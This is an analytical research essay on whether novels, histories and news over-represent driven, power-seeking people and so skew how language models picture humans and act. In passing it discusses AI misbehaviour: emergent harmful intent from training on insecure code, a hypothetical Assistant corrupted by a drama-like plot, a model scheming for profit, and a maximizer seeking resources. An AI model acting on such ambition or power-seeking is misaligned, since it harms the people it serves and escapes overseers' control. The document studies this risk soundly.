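# Whether fiction, history and news give language models an exaggerated picture of human ambition

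## The claim that writing over-represents driven people

Language models learn about people almost entirely from what people have written. That writing includes novels, histories, biographies and newspapers, which give far more space to conquerors, schemers and avengers than to people who are fairly content with an ordinary life of work and home. A model trained on it may treat humans as more ambitious and hungrier for power than they are, and may then act ambitious and power-hungry itself.

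The claim is about extreme goal-driven agents, meaning people whom a text shows giving up most other concerns for one large aim, such as conquest, revenge, wealth or a discovery. Obvious examples are Napoleon in history and, in fiction, Captain Ahab, who takes a whaling ship and its crew across the world to kill the whale that bit off his leg.

### From text predictor to Assistant

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they use a very large body of text to train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and after many repetitions the model is a text predictor.

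Suppose that after a certain kind of opening, the hero seizes the throne in 70% of the continuations in the training text and goes home in the other 30%. If a model assigns probability *q* to his seizing the throne, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. The model therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in its text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the general point that, in the ideal limit, the model's predictions approach the distribution of human-authored continuations. The model is thus trained to predict what people write, which can differ a lot from how they behave.

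Predicting a story well takes some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the text predictor behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the three writers' employer, Anthropic. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he wants it too. In the model's ending, David protects his own ambitions and writes a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The ending is also the ambitious one, though this is only one sample. It is easy to imagine David writing a good reference in a real office, but that would make a duller story.

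Marks and colleagues call such a character a persona, meaning a set of traits, values and habits that a model can adopt and maintain throughout a text. A text predictor can already work as a rough chatbot if someone gives it a transcript of a user talking to a helpful "Assistant" and has it write the Assistant's next line. Post-training, the second stage, makes this reliable. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), it may include further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer), and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. The Assistant is the helpful character that this training produces and that the model plays by default.

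Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and many researchers doubt that it builds a character from nothing. Marks and colleagues describe it as selecting and refining a persona that pretraining already supplied. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) describes the usual Assistant as the "nearest available interpolation of voices that happened to appear in the pretraining corpus". If that is right, the Assistant's character depends a good deal on whose voices the corpus contained.

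### Satisficers and maximizers

A satisficer is an agent that stops searching once it finds an option that is good enough, while a maximizer always seeks the option that scores highest on its goal. The distinction comes from the economist Herbert Simon.

In the 1955 paper that McSweeney presents in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon imagines an owner who would accept a price of $15,000. Offers may come one at a time, and the owner has to answer each before seeing the next. A satisficer takes the first offer of at least $15,000 and does not try to find out whether waiting would bring $25,000. The owner's standard, which Simon calls the "aspiration level", drifts up if good offers are easy to find and down if they are not.

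The maximizer has much more to do. Simon's appendix derives the rule, which is to refuse any offer below the average price the owner would get by waiting and choosing perfectly from then on. Suppose there are three days, with one offer a day, and each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the owner must accept the offer, which averages $15,000. On the second day only $18,000 beats waiting, so the average result from there is (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) / 3, or $16,000. On the first day the maximizer therefore turns down $15,000, while the satisficer would have sold. Even in this simple case the maximizer needs the exact odds of every future offer, which real sellers do not have.

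Simon thought that people satisfice because they have no choice. He had seen two officials in Milwaukee in the 1930s argue over how to split a playground budget between maintenance and supervision. He had learned from his economics books that they should compare the return on the last dollar spent on each, but nobody could measure those returns. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), cited a number of field studies in which business decisions fitted this account reasonably well and did not fit perfect rationality. He also complained that such studies were costly and few. They mostly concerned managers at work, so "people mostly satisfice" is a plausible extension of what he and his colleagues observed, but they did not measure it across human life.

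Satisficing also differs from moderation. It means stopping at the first option that meets a standard, however high that standard is. An owner who holds out for a million dollars and takes the first offer of a million is satisficing. And since standards rise with success, a general who keeps winning may come to regard conquering a continent as the acceptable minimum.

### The hopeful argument and the objection

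The hopeful argument is that language models should be moderate because they develop from text predictors, which imitate people. Most people settle for a good enough result, and most have ordinary standards for what is good enough. A model developed from imitating them should therefore do the job reasonably well and stop, without trying to get as much as possible out of every goal.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comes close to this without mentioning satisficing. She examines the argument that advanced AI will probably ruin the human future, and grants that a true maximizer would be dangerous. Someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes could in principle settle on red cubes, but if energy is short they compete for it, and a maximizer of almost anything has a reason to want control of resources. But full maximization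 is too hard to compute for anything that physically exists. Humans are, in her words, "pseudo-agents, at best". She adds that a system trained to have human-like goals may get quite close to them, much as image generators produce convincing faces and rarely leave out the nose. The remaining distance, which she calls *d*, shrinks with more data.

The objection is that the people in text are not a fair sample of people. Grace's faces make a good way to see it. An image generator that had learned only from photographs of film stars would get the noses right, and its faces would still be much handsomer than the ones on the bus. Adding more photographs of film stars would not help. Her *d* is the distance between a model and its examples, and the objection concerns the distance between the examples and the human race. (Grace has in mind systems that developers deliberately train on what particular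 humans care about. Pretraining on whatever people happened to publish is a different exercise.)

Writers tend to skip the ordinary (reporting bias), and newsrooms have explicit criteria for doing so (news values). Only a strong preference for driven people could distort the picture much. If one person in a thousand were an extreme goal-driven agent, and writers gave each such person 250 times as many words as anyone else, about a fifth of all words about people would concern that one in a thousand. Both figures are made up, and the real ratio would have to be counted.

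The objection needs three things to be true:

1. Text gives extreme goal-driven agents a larger share than they have among real people.
2. The model's picture of people takes on the same skew.
3. The model acts on that picture.

Novels and histories surely favor driven people, but they are only part of what a model reads. A forum thread about a leaking tap also shows what its writers want, and most of them only want to fix the leak. If there is enough writing of that kind, the overall skew in text could be small even though the skew in fiction is enormous.

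Even if writing heavily over-represents driven people, a language model could learn which genres they appear in, because its predictions depend on context. It could learn to expect conquerors in novels and people with household leaks on plumbing forums. Its picture of people would then be skewed only in genres that are themselves skewed. The problem would arise when the context doesn't indicate a genre, such as when someone asks the model what a typical person would do or tells it to play an unspecified human. How the model portrays people in those cases would have to be tested, because it can't be determined from the theory of prediction.

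A model could also have a badly distorted view of humanity and still behave well, because post-training has pushed it toward one particular character who is helpful and fairly mild. But Marks and colleagues expect that when AI systems do behave dangerously, the causes will be familiar from human beings, and their short list of causes includes ambition and megalomania. The 2026 experiments in *Story Imprinting* provide some direct evidence that the traits of human characters in stories can pass to the Assistant.

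Minder and colleagues tested something related on a larger scale. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining set, which lengthened it by only around half a percent, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the result. After post-training, that model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values. Models trained without the reflections ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model trained on them only at the end of pretraining. So a small amount of text, present from the start, can change an Assistant's priorities. But each reflection followed a special marker that later introduced the Assistant's replies, and the benefits shrank when post-training did not match the reflections. A novel about a conqueror has no such marker, so the result makes it more plausible that text shapes a model's conduct, but it doesn't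 show that stories about other people have that effect.

Driven behavior in a finished model would not prove that writing over-represents driven people either, because reinforcement learning can produce single-minded pursuit of a goal without any influence from literature. Marks and colleagues mention networks that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games, and they expect heavier post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from a persona. A model that schemes to raise its profits may have learned this from books about tycoons or from training that rewarded profit.

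Stories can also present driven people as warnings. In *Moby-Dick*, Ahab's pursuit of the whale kills him and nearly all his crew. If authors mostly treat driven characters this way, a model might learn to avoid their example, which would affect its conduct, the last item in the list. Ahab's fate doesn't change the number of driven characters in fiction, and readers can't infer from it how common such captains are.

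Marks and colleagues offer an analogy that favors the optimist. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Something similar happens in models. Training a model to insert security holes into code without being asked can lead it to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but this broader effect goes away if the same examples include a request for insecure code. That request, however, appears right beside the conduct it excuses, whereas Ahab's death comes hundreds of pages after his oath.

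### A driven person is not a maximizer

A language model that has learned from Ahab will not necessarily pursue one goal without limit, because Ahab himself does not quite do that. In *Moby Dick*, Melville says that Ahab seemed ready to sacrifice every mortal interest to his one passion, then spends a chapter explaining why he still hunts ordinary whales. Most of the reasons are tactical: the crew may turn on him if they have nothing to do and no prospect of pay. An agent maximizing a single goal would reason the same way, so these reasons don't distinguish Ahab from one. But the first reason Melville gives is a habit that serves no goal. Ahab may have been "far too wedded to a fiery whaleman's ways" to give up the regular work of a voyage.

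Near the end of *Moby-Dick*, Ahab weeps at the rail. He is exhausted and has spent less than three of the last forty years ashore. He thinks of the wife he left the day after their wedding and of his boy waking from a nap, and asks what drives him on "against all natural lovings and longings". The question makes sense only for someone who wants several things at once and cannot reconcile them. A maximizer would have weighed wife, child and whale on a single scale long before, and would feel no pull toward what it gave up.

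Napoleon is a harder case because he boasted that he never stopped working. Selin's *Napoleon the Workaholic* quotes him as saying that he worked at dinner and in the theatre, and that he once got up at two in the morning and found twenty mistakes in the army reports. He sent his notes to the minister, whose clerks made the corrections. Simon lists dividing up work like this among the devices for coping with a limited mind. Not all of Napoleon's activity was about conquest. Napoleon Empire's *Chronology 1812* describes him writing to his wife about the fine weather in Moscow that autumn, when much of the city had burnt and the Tsar was ignoring his offers of peace. On October 15, ten days after he began preparing to leave, he signed a decree reorganizing the Comédie-Française, a theatre company in Paris.

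So even if text over-represents such men, and a model absorbs the skew and acts on it, the model has still learned human ambition, along with human habits, fatigue and side interests. Grace, by contrast, imagines a thermostat that has become a maximizer and builds a vast mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Nobody in a novel or a history is like that. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Napoleon was interested in the theatre and still led his army to disaster in Russia, and Grace also thinks that humans already resemble maximizers closely enough to be alarming.

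## Why writers select unusual people, and what a text predictor would learn from them

Writers leave out ordinary contentment, though few mean to exaggerate human ambition. Novelists want readers to keep reading, editors want front pages that sell, and people writing to friends skip what their friends already know. Whether they write about ambition instead depends on the kind of writing.

### Plots need someone who wants something

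Aristotle's *Poetics* defines tragedy as the imitation of an action and ranks plot above character. In the 1970s, psychologists developed a similar idea into "story grammars", rules that break a simple story into a setting, an event that gives the main character a goal, the attempts to reach it, and the outcome. The psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that people tell stories largely to make sense of departures from what they expect. For example, people would want to know why a man bought four thousand stamps, but not why he bought one.

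Research on reading supports the emphasis on goals. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014) reviews studies showing that people understand a story better when they can see what caused each event and what the characters intended. In one of these studies, Trabasso and Sperry found that readers were more likely to remember an event if it belonged to the chain of causes leading to the outcome.

Riedl and Young, who were building a program to write stories, use a toy example to show what goes wrong when characters have no goals. A king, a knight and a princess live in a castle with a tower. The human author asks for an ending with the king dead and the princess locked in the tower. A standard planning program accepts any workable sequence of actions that reaches this ending, so it may have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in, which would baffle a reader. In a better version,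 the princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes to her, she turns him down, the king locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. Riedl and Young's program looks for goals that would explain what each character does. In their tests, its stories made the characters' intentions clearer to readers than a standard planner's stories did.

None of these goals is especially ambitious. The king, for example, wants to get married. But plots also need obstacles, and obstacles favor characters who don't give up. Simon's satisficer lowers the standard when good offers are scarce, so a satisficing king would propose to somebody else and the story would end by the third step. A satisficing Ahab would fill his hold with whale oil and sail home. To sustain a long story, an author needs either a character who refuses to settle or outside troubles, such as a war or a flood, that make an ordinary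 wish hard to satisfy. Only a character who refuses to settle is an extreme goal-driven agent, and the theory of plot doesn't explain why authors would prefer such characters to outside troubles.

Fiction has also come to feature a wider range of people. *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the literary scholar Nicholas Paige, who found that French novels of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries turned increasingly from figures of history and myth to invented private people. Dubourg and colleagues also had a GPT model score more than 65,000 works, dating from 2000 BCE to 2020, for how far their protagonists, events and settings depart from reality. The scores rose steadily, but they don't measure ambition, because an invented hero may be ambitious or not. The model also scored each work from little more than its title,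 author and date. Paige's finding is more useful here, because it suggests that plots came to focus less often on kings and generals.

Emma Bovary, a private individual, runs up ruinous debts trying to live like the women in the romances she read as a girl. She is an early fictional example of someone learning about people from an unrepresentative corpus.

### What gets into the newspaper

Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compare the world to an enormous set of radio stations all broadcasting at once, from which a newspaper has to choose what to pick up. They propose twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. Some concern timing and surprise. For example, a murder is easy for a daily paper to report because it happens between two issues, while the building of a dam goes unnoticed until its inauguration. Other factors concern who is involved.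 The two most relevant to ambition are preferences for elite people and for events that seem to be the work of particular individuals.

Galtung and Ruge expect elite people to dominate the news partly because their actions usually have larger consequences, and partly because they can represent everybody. Much of what a newspaper reports about the king's birthday would be true of anyone's, but an editor has no reason to pick one ordinary citizen's birthday over another's. As a result, "ordinary people are not even given the chance of representing themselves".

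A separate distortion is that news tends to present events as the actions of named people rather than the outcome of social forces. Galtung and Ruge offer five explanations, including a culture that sees man as master of his own destiny and the fact that a reporter can photograph and interview a person but not a structure. This habit doesn't necessarily put more driven people in the news, but it makes the people who appear there look more in command of events. A model trained on news could therefore overestimate how much determination achieves, even if it correctly judged how common determination is.

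Galtung and Ruge said explicitly that these were hypotheses. In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill tested them on 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers, the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*, in March 1999. They found elite people in 588 of the stories (46%), something negative in 454 (36%) and a focus on particular persons in 417 (33%). They admit that the coding took a lot of subjective judgment, and a study of published stories can't show what the editors rejected.

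Many of the elite people in the stories turned out to be soap stars, athletes and royals, and one story was about David Beckham's haircut. Harcup and O'Neill complained that a category containing both the Spice Girls and the President of the United States explains little, and their revised list separates "the power elite" from "celebrity". That separation matters for the claim about ambition. Footballers and pop stars are probably more driven than average, since few people reach the top of either trade by accident, but a story about a haircut doesn't describe that drive. A newspaper can heavily over-represent famous people while reporting almost nothing about what they want or what they gave up for fame.

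The 1965 list has no criterion of conflict, though later summaries sometimes credit it with one. Its closest criterion is bad consequences. Conflict does appear in Harcup and O'Neill's 2016 revision, where, according to the podcast Bite Size Comms, it ranks third, behind exclusives and bad news, and covers arguments, strikes and warfare. Conflict plays the role in news that obstacles play in novels, because it requires at least two parties who want incompatible things. Those wants can be modest, as with most strikers, who want better pay and would go back to work if they got it.

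When ordinary people reach the news, it is usually because something has happened to them. In TRANSCEND's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020), Galtung observes that most people in poor countries can make the news only through something "super-negative", such as an earthquake or a war, while the elite of rich countries can make it by having a baby. A model would learn how humans pursue their aims from the people newspapers show taking action, and ordinary people are probably even rarer among them than in the news as a whole.

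### Great men and surviving papers

Galtung and Ruge compare this sort of news to "traditional personified historical analysis". Thomas Carlyle, a famous advocate of that tradition, said in lectures in 1840 that world history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". Herbert Spencer replied in the 1870s that a society has to produce its great man before he can change it. In the twentieth century, social historians also chose different subjects. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) is about weavers, stocking-makers and artisans, and the French historians around the journal *Annales* wrote about harvests, prices and trade routes that no individual controlled.

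Carlyle argued that great men cause historical change, and Spencer disagreed. A language model's training depends on whom writers cover, and biographers tend to choose the kind of people Carlyle had in mind, even if he was wrong about causes. Social historians write more about ordinary people, but their field developed late and has not displaced books about figures like Napoleon.

Even a historian who wants to write about peasants has to work with the documents that survive. Kings had clerks and archives, while most villagers left no more than a line in a parish register for a baptism, a marriage and a burial. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie could describe daily life in Montaillou, a village in the Pyrenees, in the early fourteenth century because a bishop hunting for heretics had his scribes record the villagers' testimony. Ordinary people often enter the archive because somebody with power took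 an interest in them.

Cyc is an old artificial intelligence project whose developers built a database of common-sense knowledge by hand. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) repeats a story from Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, that the system at one point "concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous", because the only people in its database from earlier times were famous. This mistake illustrates the objection to the hopeful argument, with fame in place of ambition. A modern training set is less one-sided, since it contains a fair amount of social history and a good deal of genealogy.

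### Leaving out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme use the term reporting bias for any mismatch between how often something happens and how often people write about it. They trace much of it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the conversational rule that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. People mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is the usual yellow. The other cause is that writers know some subjects grip readers, however rare those subjects are.

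The effect shows up in word counts. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is fifteen times as common as "was on time". "Won the race" appears six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have one winner and many losers.

The racing figures are the most relevant of these to ambition. They suggest that text over-represents success, but they don't show that it over-represents people who would sacrifice everything to succeed. Ordinary life also appears in the same text, where "spoke" and "laughed" are both clearly more frequent than "murdered". Gordon and Van Durme also expect the bias to differ between genres, so a figure for the whole web would not apply to novels.

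Writing also contains clues that correct the bias. Someone who complains of not having slept in days implies that people normally sleep every day. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" takes it for granted that groceries cost money. Gordon and Van Durme recommend collecting sentences like these, because they reveal what writers expect readers to know already. The same method would work for ambition. An obituary that calls a man unusually ambitious implies that most men are less so, and the word "workaholic" would have no use if everybody worked like Napoleon. A model that learned only from raw frequency would miss this. But to predict the next word well, it helps to know what writers treat as surprising, so training gives a model some reason to pick up the norm along with the exceptions. (How far real models manage this is a matter for tests.)

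### A worked example

The skew differs so much between kinds of writing that a single ratio for all text, like the one in the earlier illustration, is too crude. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an extreme goal-driven agent, and that stories and news give each such person 200 times the coverage of anyone else. These numbers are invented. The share of extreme people in stories and news is then

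0.001 × 200 / (0.001 × 200 + 0.999) ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Suppose also that stories and news make up a fifth of all text, and that the rest covers people in proportion to their numbers. The share across all text is

0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4%. That is 34 times the true share, and yet more than 96% of the people in this imaginary corpus are ordinary.

The result assumes that stories and news, which make up a fifth of the words, also contain a fifth of the mentions of people. The real fraction may be much higher, because novels mention people constantly, while software code and product manuals hardly mention anyone. If stories and news mention people four times as often per word as other text does, they contain half of all the mentions in the corpus, and the overall share rises to about 8%.

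Writers can favor some events over others by a ratio far higher than 200. Gordon and Van Durme report 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in the United States in 2006. Their web text contains about 604,000 mentions of plane crashes and about 269,000 of motorcycle crashes. That is about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash, a ratio of more than 2,000. The comparison is loose because web pages discuss crashes from every year and every country.

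On the other hand, the 200 has to be an average over all extreme people, including those nobody wrote about. For every Napoleon, there may be thousands of people who gave up friends and sleep for a perpetual motion machine or a failed restaurant and were never written about. If most driven people are obscure, the average could be well below 200 even though Napoleon's own ratio is enormous.

### Context and genre

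The main theoretical reply to the worry about skewed text is that a text predictor's predictions depend on context, and what kind of text it is reading is usually clear very early. It therefore doesn't learn 3.4%, or any other single share. For example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. The model continued the sentence as a line in a programmer's notebook file and then produced several lines of software settings rather than a poem, presumably because such files often contain stray sentences of that kind.

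The reply can use the same made-up numbers. Let *w* be the probability, judging from the text so far, that the document is a story or a news report. The expected share of extreme people is then

*w* × 0.17 + (1 − *w*) × 0.001.

For an office email, *w* might be 0.02, which gives a share of about 0.4%. For a poem that opens by invoking the Muse, *w* is nearly 1 and the share is 17%. A good predictor can therefore learn the full skew of literature and still predict ordinary people in office emails.

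The second part of the reply is that every text has an author, and most authors are ordinary people. Someone who writes a novel about a conqueror usually has ordinary ambitions. If a model learns about people by inferring who wrote its training text, it learns from far more ordinary people than a count of characters would suggest.

### Authors, characters and personas

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the clearest account of how a predictor could learn about authors. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and isn't labeled with the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

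The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but the network learned to write coherent articles. When Andreas sampled new ones, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and the remaining 36% fitted only the author who believes everything, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A simple readout from the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to its average for A authors, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. The network had learned to distinguish the types of author and could imitate a particular one, but its output did not express a single overall view of the propositions.

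Andreas then describes real text in the same terms. A population contains agents with beliefs *B* and desires *D*. Each forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance *U*:

*p*(*U*) = Σ *p*(*U* | *I*) *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*) *p*(*B*, *D*),

where the sum runs over all beliefs, desires and intentions. Training text contains only the utterances, but a model that works back to the beliefs and desires behind them will predict the next words better. Minder and colleagues make the same point about personas: someone may be formal at work and casual with friends, but the same values lie behind both, so a model that infers those values has an easier job.

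Some evidence from real models fits this picture. Andreas cites work by Radford and colleagues in 2017, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy, and forcing it up or down changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas also describes a test of common misconceptions, on which a model answered about 38% of questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained facts that would help answer the questions, so they changed only what sort of person seemed to be answering.

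These are narrow traits in old models, and Andreas warned that they fall well short of a general representation of human desires. Still, if a hint about the speaker can change how truthful a model is, such a hint could plausibly change how ambitious the model is too.

The relevant term for the claim about ambition is *p*(*B*, *D*), the population of agents, who are authors in Andreas's equation. When Tolstoy writes about Napoleon invading Russia, the desires in the equation are Tolstoy's, and Napoleon's appear only in the utterance. This is why the reply can treat the agents as ordinary people. However, models also infer what characters want, as in the story of Linda and David, so a model trained on *War and Peace* learns to represent both Tolstoy and Napoleon.

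So the ordinariness of authors helps only when the model writes in an author's own voice, as it would when continuing an email or a forum post. If it plays a villain in a thriller, the villain will still poison somebody, even if the model is faithfully imitating a contented author. It therefore matters whether an AI assistant is more like an author or a character. Its replies look like an author's, because it speaks for itself and usually about something practical. But Marks and colleagues think of it as something like a character in a story that the model generates. If they are right, the mildness of the average author does little to protect the assistant from picking up exaggerated ambitions.

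In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus takes a related view, comparing a text predictor to the laws of physics, which govern rocks and people alike without sharing anyone's aims. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters it produces "simulacra". A predictor can simulate an agent with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better predictor does not automatically produce more single-minded agents, and it should also be better at predicting lazy people.

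*Simulators* adds that the model may simulate a "virtual author" whose purposes differ from the characters'. An ambitious villain undone by hubris is a predictable pattern, so a predictor might have the villain make a fatal mistake just when the plan is about to succeed. Nobody should rely on this tendency for safety outside a story.

Marks and colleagues build on both accounts. As they describe it, post-training narrows the range of characters the model is likely to play, much as Andreas narrowed his network to A authors. If the resulting character is a helpful professional, the conquerors in the training text matter no more than the encyclopedia's B authors did.

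### Where the reply fails

The argument from context holds in genres where conquerors don't belong, but it fails when the context itself suggests a drama. If a prompt reads enough like the start of a story for *w* to reach 0.9, the expected share of extreme people is back up to 15%. That figure is an average over everyone in the story, including minor characters. Prompts tend to give the model the leading role, for which the share is probably higher.

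Some prompts explicitly ask for an extreme character. *Simulators* describes one that casts the model as a desperate smuggler who must take a bucket of radioactive material across several borders for Al Qaeda, and the model works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. The desperation came from the prompt, so this tells us little about the model's picture of people. A harder case is a prompt that is meant to describe a workplace but accidentally reads like a thriller. Suppose a tester tells a model that it manages a company's email, that tonight it has found proof that the chief executive is a fraud, and that the board votes in the morning. Such situations are rare in real offices but common in fiction, where somebody nearly always acts.

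Marks and colleagues worry about a subtler version, in which the plot corrupts a character who has no ambition. They imagine a model that simulates a whole story with the Assistant in it, and the story resembles *Breaking Bad*, the television series about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord. The Assistant would be sincerely helpful at first and become corrupt later because that is how such stories go. Inspecting its character at the start would not reveal the problem, which lies in the expected plot. They raise this as a possibility and give no case of it happening, but it shows that a model could have an accurate picture of people as they are at the start of a story and still act on an inaccurate picture of what happens to them.

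The reply also weakens in situations that have no ordinary precedent in text. According to *Simulators*, the vast majority of prompts that produce coherent behavior never occur in the training data, and the model handles them by recombining what it has learned. This is usually harmless because the parts are familiar. For example, a request to reschedule a dentist's appointment in the style of a pirate may be new, but the training data includes plenty of text about both dentists and pirates.

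The hard cases are those in which the nearest precedents are dramatic. Marks and colleagues mention a future system that directly operates machinery in hundreds of factories around the world as a setting in which an AI might stop behaving like any persona. If it still behaved like one, it is unclear which persona that would be. Nobody has done that job. People who came close were industrialists, and what survives about them is mostly biography. A model could also draw on maintenance manuals and shift logs, which would give it a much duller and safer role, and no theory of prediction settles which of the two roles it will adopt. Developers can probably make the duller role more likely by describing the job as a dull one.

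Reporting bias makes this worse because a satisficer's most characteristic act is to stop, and people seldom write about stopping. A plant supervisor who checks the gauges, finds them acceptable and does nothing more may leave only a tick on a form. If the supervisor instead kept adjusting the controls until the boiler exploded, there would be an inquiry and perhaps a film about it. Text may therefore contain fewer examples of people leaving things as they are than of almost anything else they do every day, and the few that exist are probably concentrated in logs and checklists. A model would have good examples to follow in the settings those records cover, but in a new kind of job it would have to infer from little evidence that a competent person would have left things as they were.

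Finally, the reply describes a pure text predictor, and a finished model is not quite that. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message about tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, one of which the model strongly prefers. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the preferred task, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the text predictor from which Sonnet 4.5 was made typically put the odds near 50%. Post-training had changed the model's expectations about a coin toss in a user's message. The Assistant's character could affect predictions about people in the same way, with a mild Assistant making them milder than the corpus warrants and an ambitious one making them more ambitious. A finished model's picture of humanity may therefore differ from its training text, even in a genre it recognizes well.

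## Counts of who appears in fiction, biography and news

Every five years, volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project record the people who appear in one day's news in countries around the world. In 2025, women made up 26% of those people, up from 17% in 1995. Since women are about half the population, a man is nearly three times as likely as a woman to be in the news.

Nobody can make the same comparison for ambition, because every census records sex but none records how many people are extreme goal-driven agents. Volunteers coding newspaper stories would also have trouble identifying such people. Researchers have mostly counted things that are easier to see, such as what characters do, how much schemers talk and which jobs films mention. These counts put loose limits on how overrepresented extremely ambitious people are, and a few suggest that the skew is smaller than novels like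 *Moby-Dick* would lead a reader to expect.

### What characters do

Andrew Piper, who studies literature with computers, examined the behavior of fictional characters in *What Do Characters Do?* (2023). According to *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024), Piper's research found that fiction strongly emphasizes what characters do with their bodies and senses, such as looking, touching and walking, and that this emphasis has grown over time.

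The 2024 paper also examined which kinds of words best distinguish fiction from other writing. In its main collection, the most distinctive were verbs of perception, nouns for body parts and verbs of physical contact. In historical fiction, verbs of motion replaced verbs of contact. Fan fiction gave similar results with less weight on perception, while folktales relied much more on words for plants, animals and food. A collection of English-language fiction from around the world closely resembled the main one.

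In *The Social Lives of Literary Characters*, Piper et al. (2024) gathered 13,395 annotations from volunteers and found that fictional narratives favor more physical interactions between characters. The characters' social networks are also denser and divide less neatly into separate groups.

Novels also devote many words to inner life. *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels* (Mian, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) includes chapter-by-chapter counts that literary scholars made by hand for two books. *Pride and Prejudice* has about 2,000 phrases in which a character thinks, feels, intends or perceives something, and about 1,800 in which one acts. *Jane Eyre* has 4,186 of the first kind and 5,453 of the second. Most of the actions are presumably small, like the paper's example of Charlotte appearing at a door.

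These counts are weak evidence about ambition, because they include a verb of motion and a verb of contact whether a man crosses a room to embrace his brother or to stab the king. They do show that the actions fiction describes are more ordinary than its plots. Even a novel about a conqueror includes everyday movements such as climbing stairs, and a language model spends much of its training on sentences of that sort.

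Real life contains even less drama than fiction. In recent years of the American Time Use Survey, people aged 15 and over slept about nine hours a day and had about five hours of leisure, around half of it spent watching television. They worked between three and four hours a day, averaged over weekends and people without jobs. A novel can skip the sleep with a phrase such as "the next morning". Time diaries sort activities by purpose, such as cooking or looking after children, while the studies of fiction sort verbs by type, so dividing one set of figures by the other would not give a meaningful measure of skew.

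### Why characters make their decisions

A count of motives bears more directly on the objection, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide one in *Character is Destiny*, as a by-product of testing whether language models could predict the decisions of characters in novels. They took chapter summaries, character descriptions and analyses by literary experts from a study-guide website. They then used GPT-4 to pick out 1,462 important decisions from 388 novels, write a multiple-choice question about each, and sort the decisions into twelve categories of motive.

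"Power and Control" accounts for 4.81% of the decisions and "Intrigue and Betrayal" for 4.09%. "Values and Beliefs" accounts for 27.12%, more than five times the share for power. (The published shares add up to about 113%, although each decision should have only one category. Scaling them down to 100% gives roughly 4% for power and 24% for values.)

This appears to weaken the claim that fiction is full of people seeking power, but there are several reasons to discount the evidence.

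The 4.81% is probably too low as an estimate of all power-seeking, because the categories overlap. Xu and colleagues place power among the "plot-driven" motives, where outside events push the character along. A character who has always wanted a throne could just as well belong under "Desires and Goals", and the description of another category also lists power and wealth among the things characters pursue.

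The selection also favored choices that weren't about power. The instructions told GPT-4 to find the life choice that best reflected a character's personality, past experiences and relationships. A general's fifth campaign may reveal little about him that the first four didn't, so GPT-4 might have picked his decision to spare a prisoner instead. Xu and colleagues also tried to leave out very popular books, because models might have memorized them, and they excluded biographies. Other people quote, review and summarize popular books, so these books probably have more influence on a training corpus than their length suggests.

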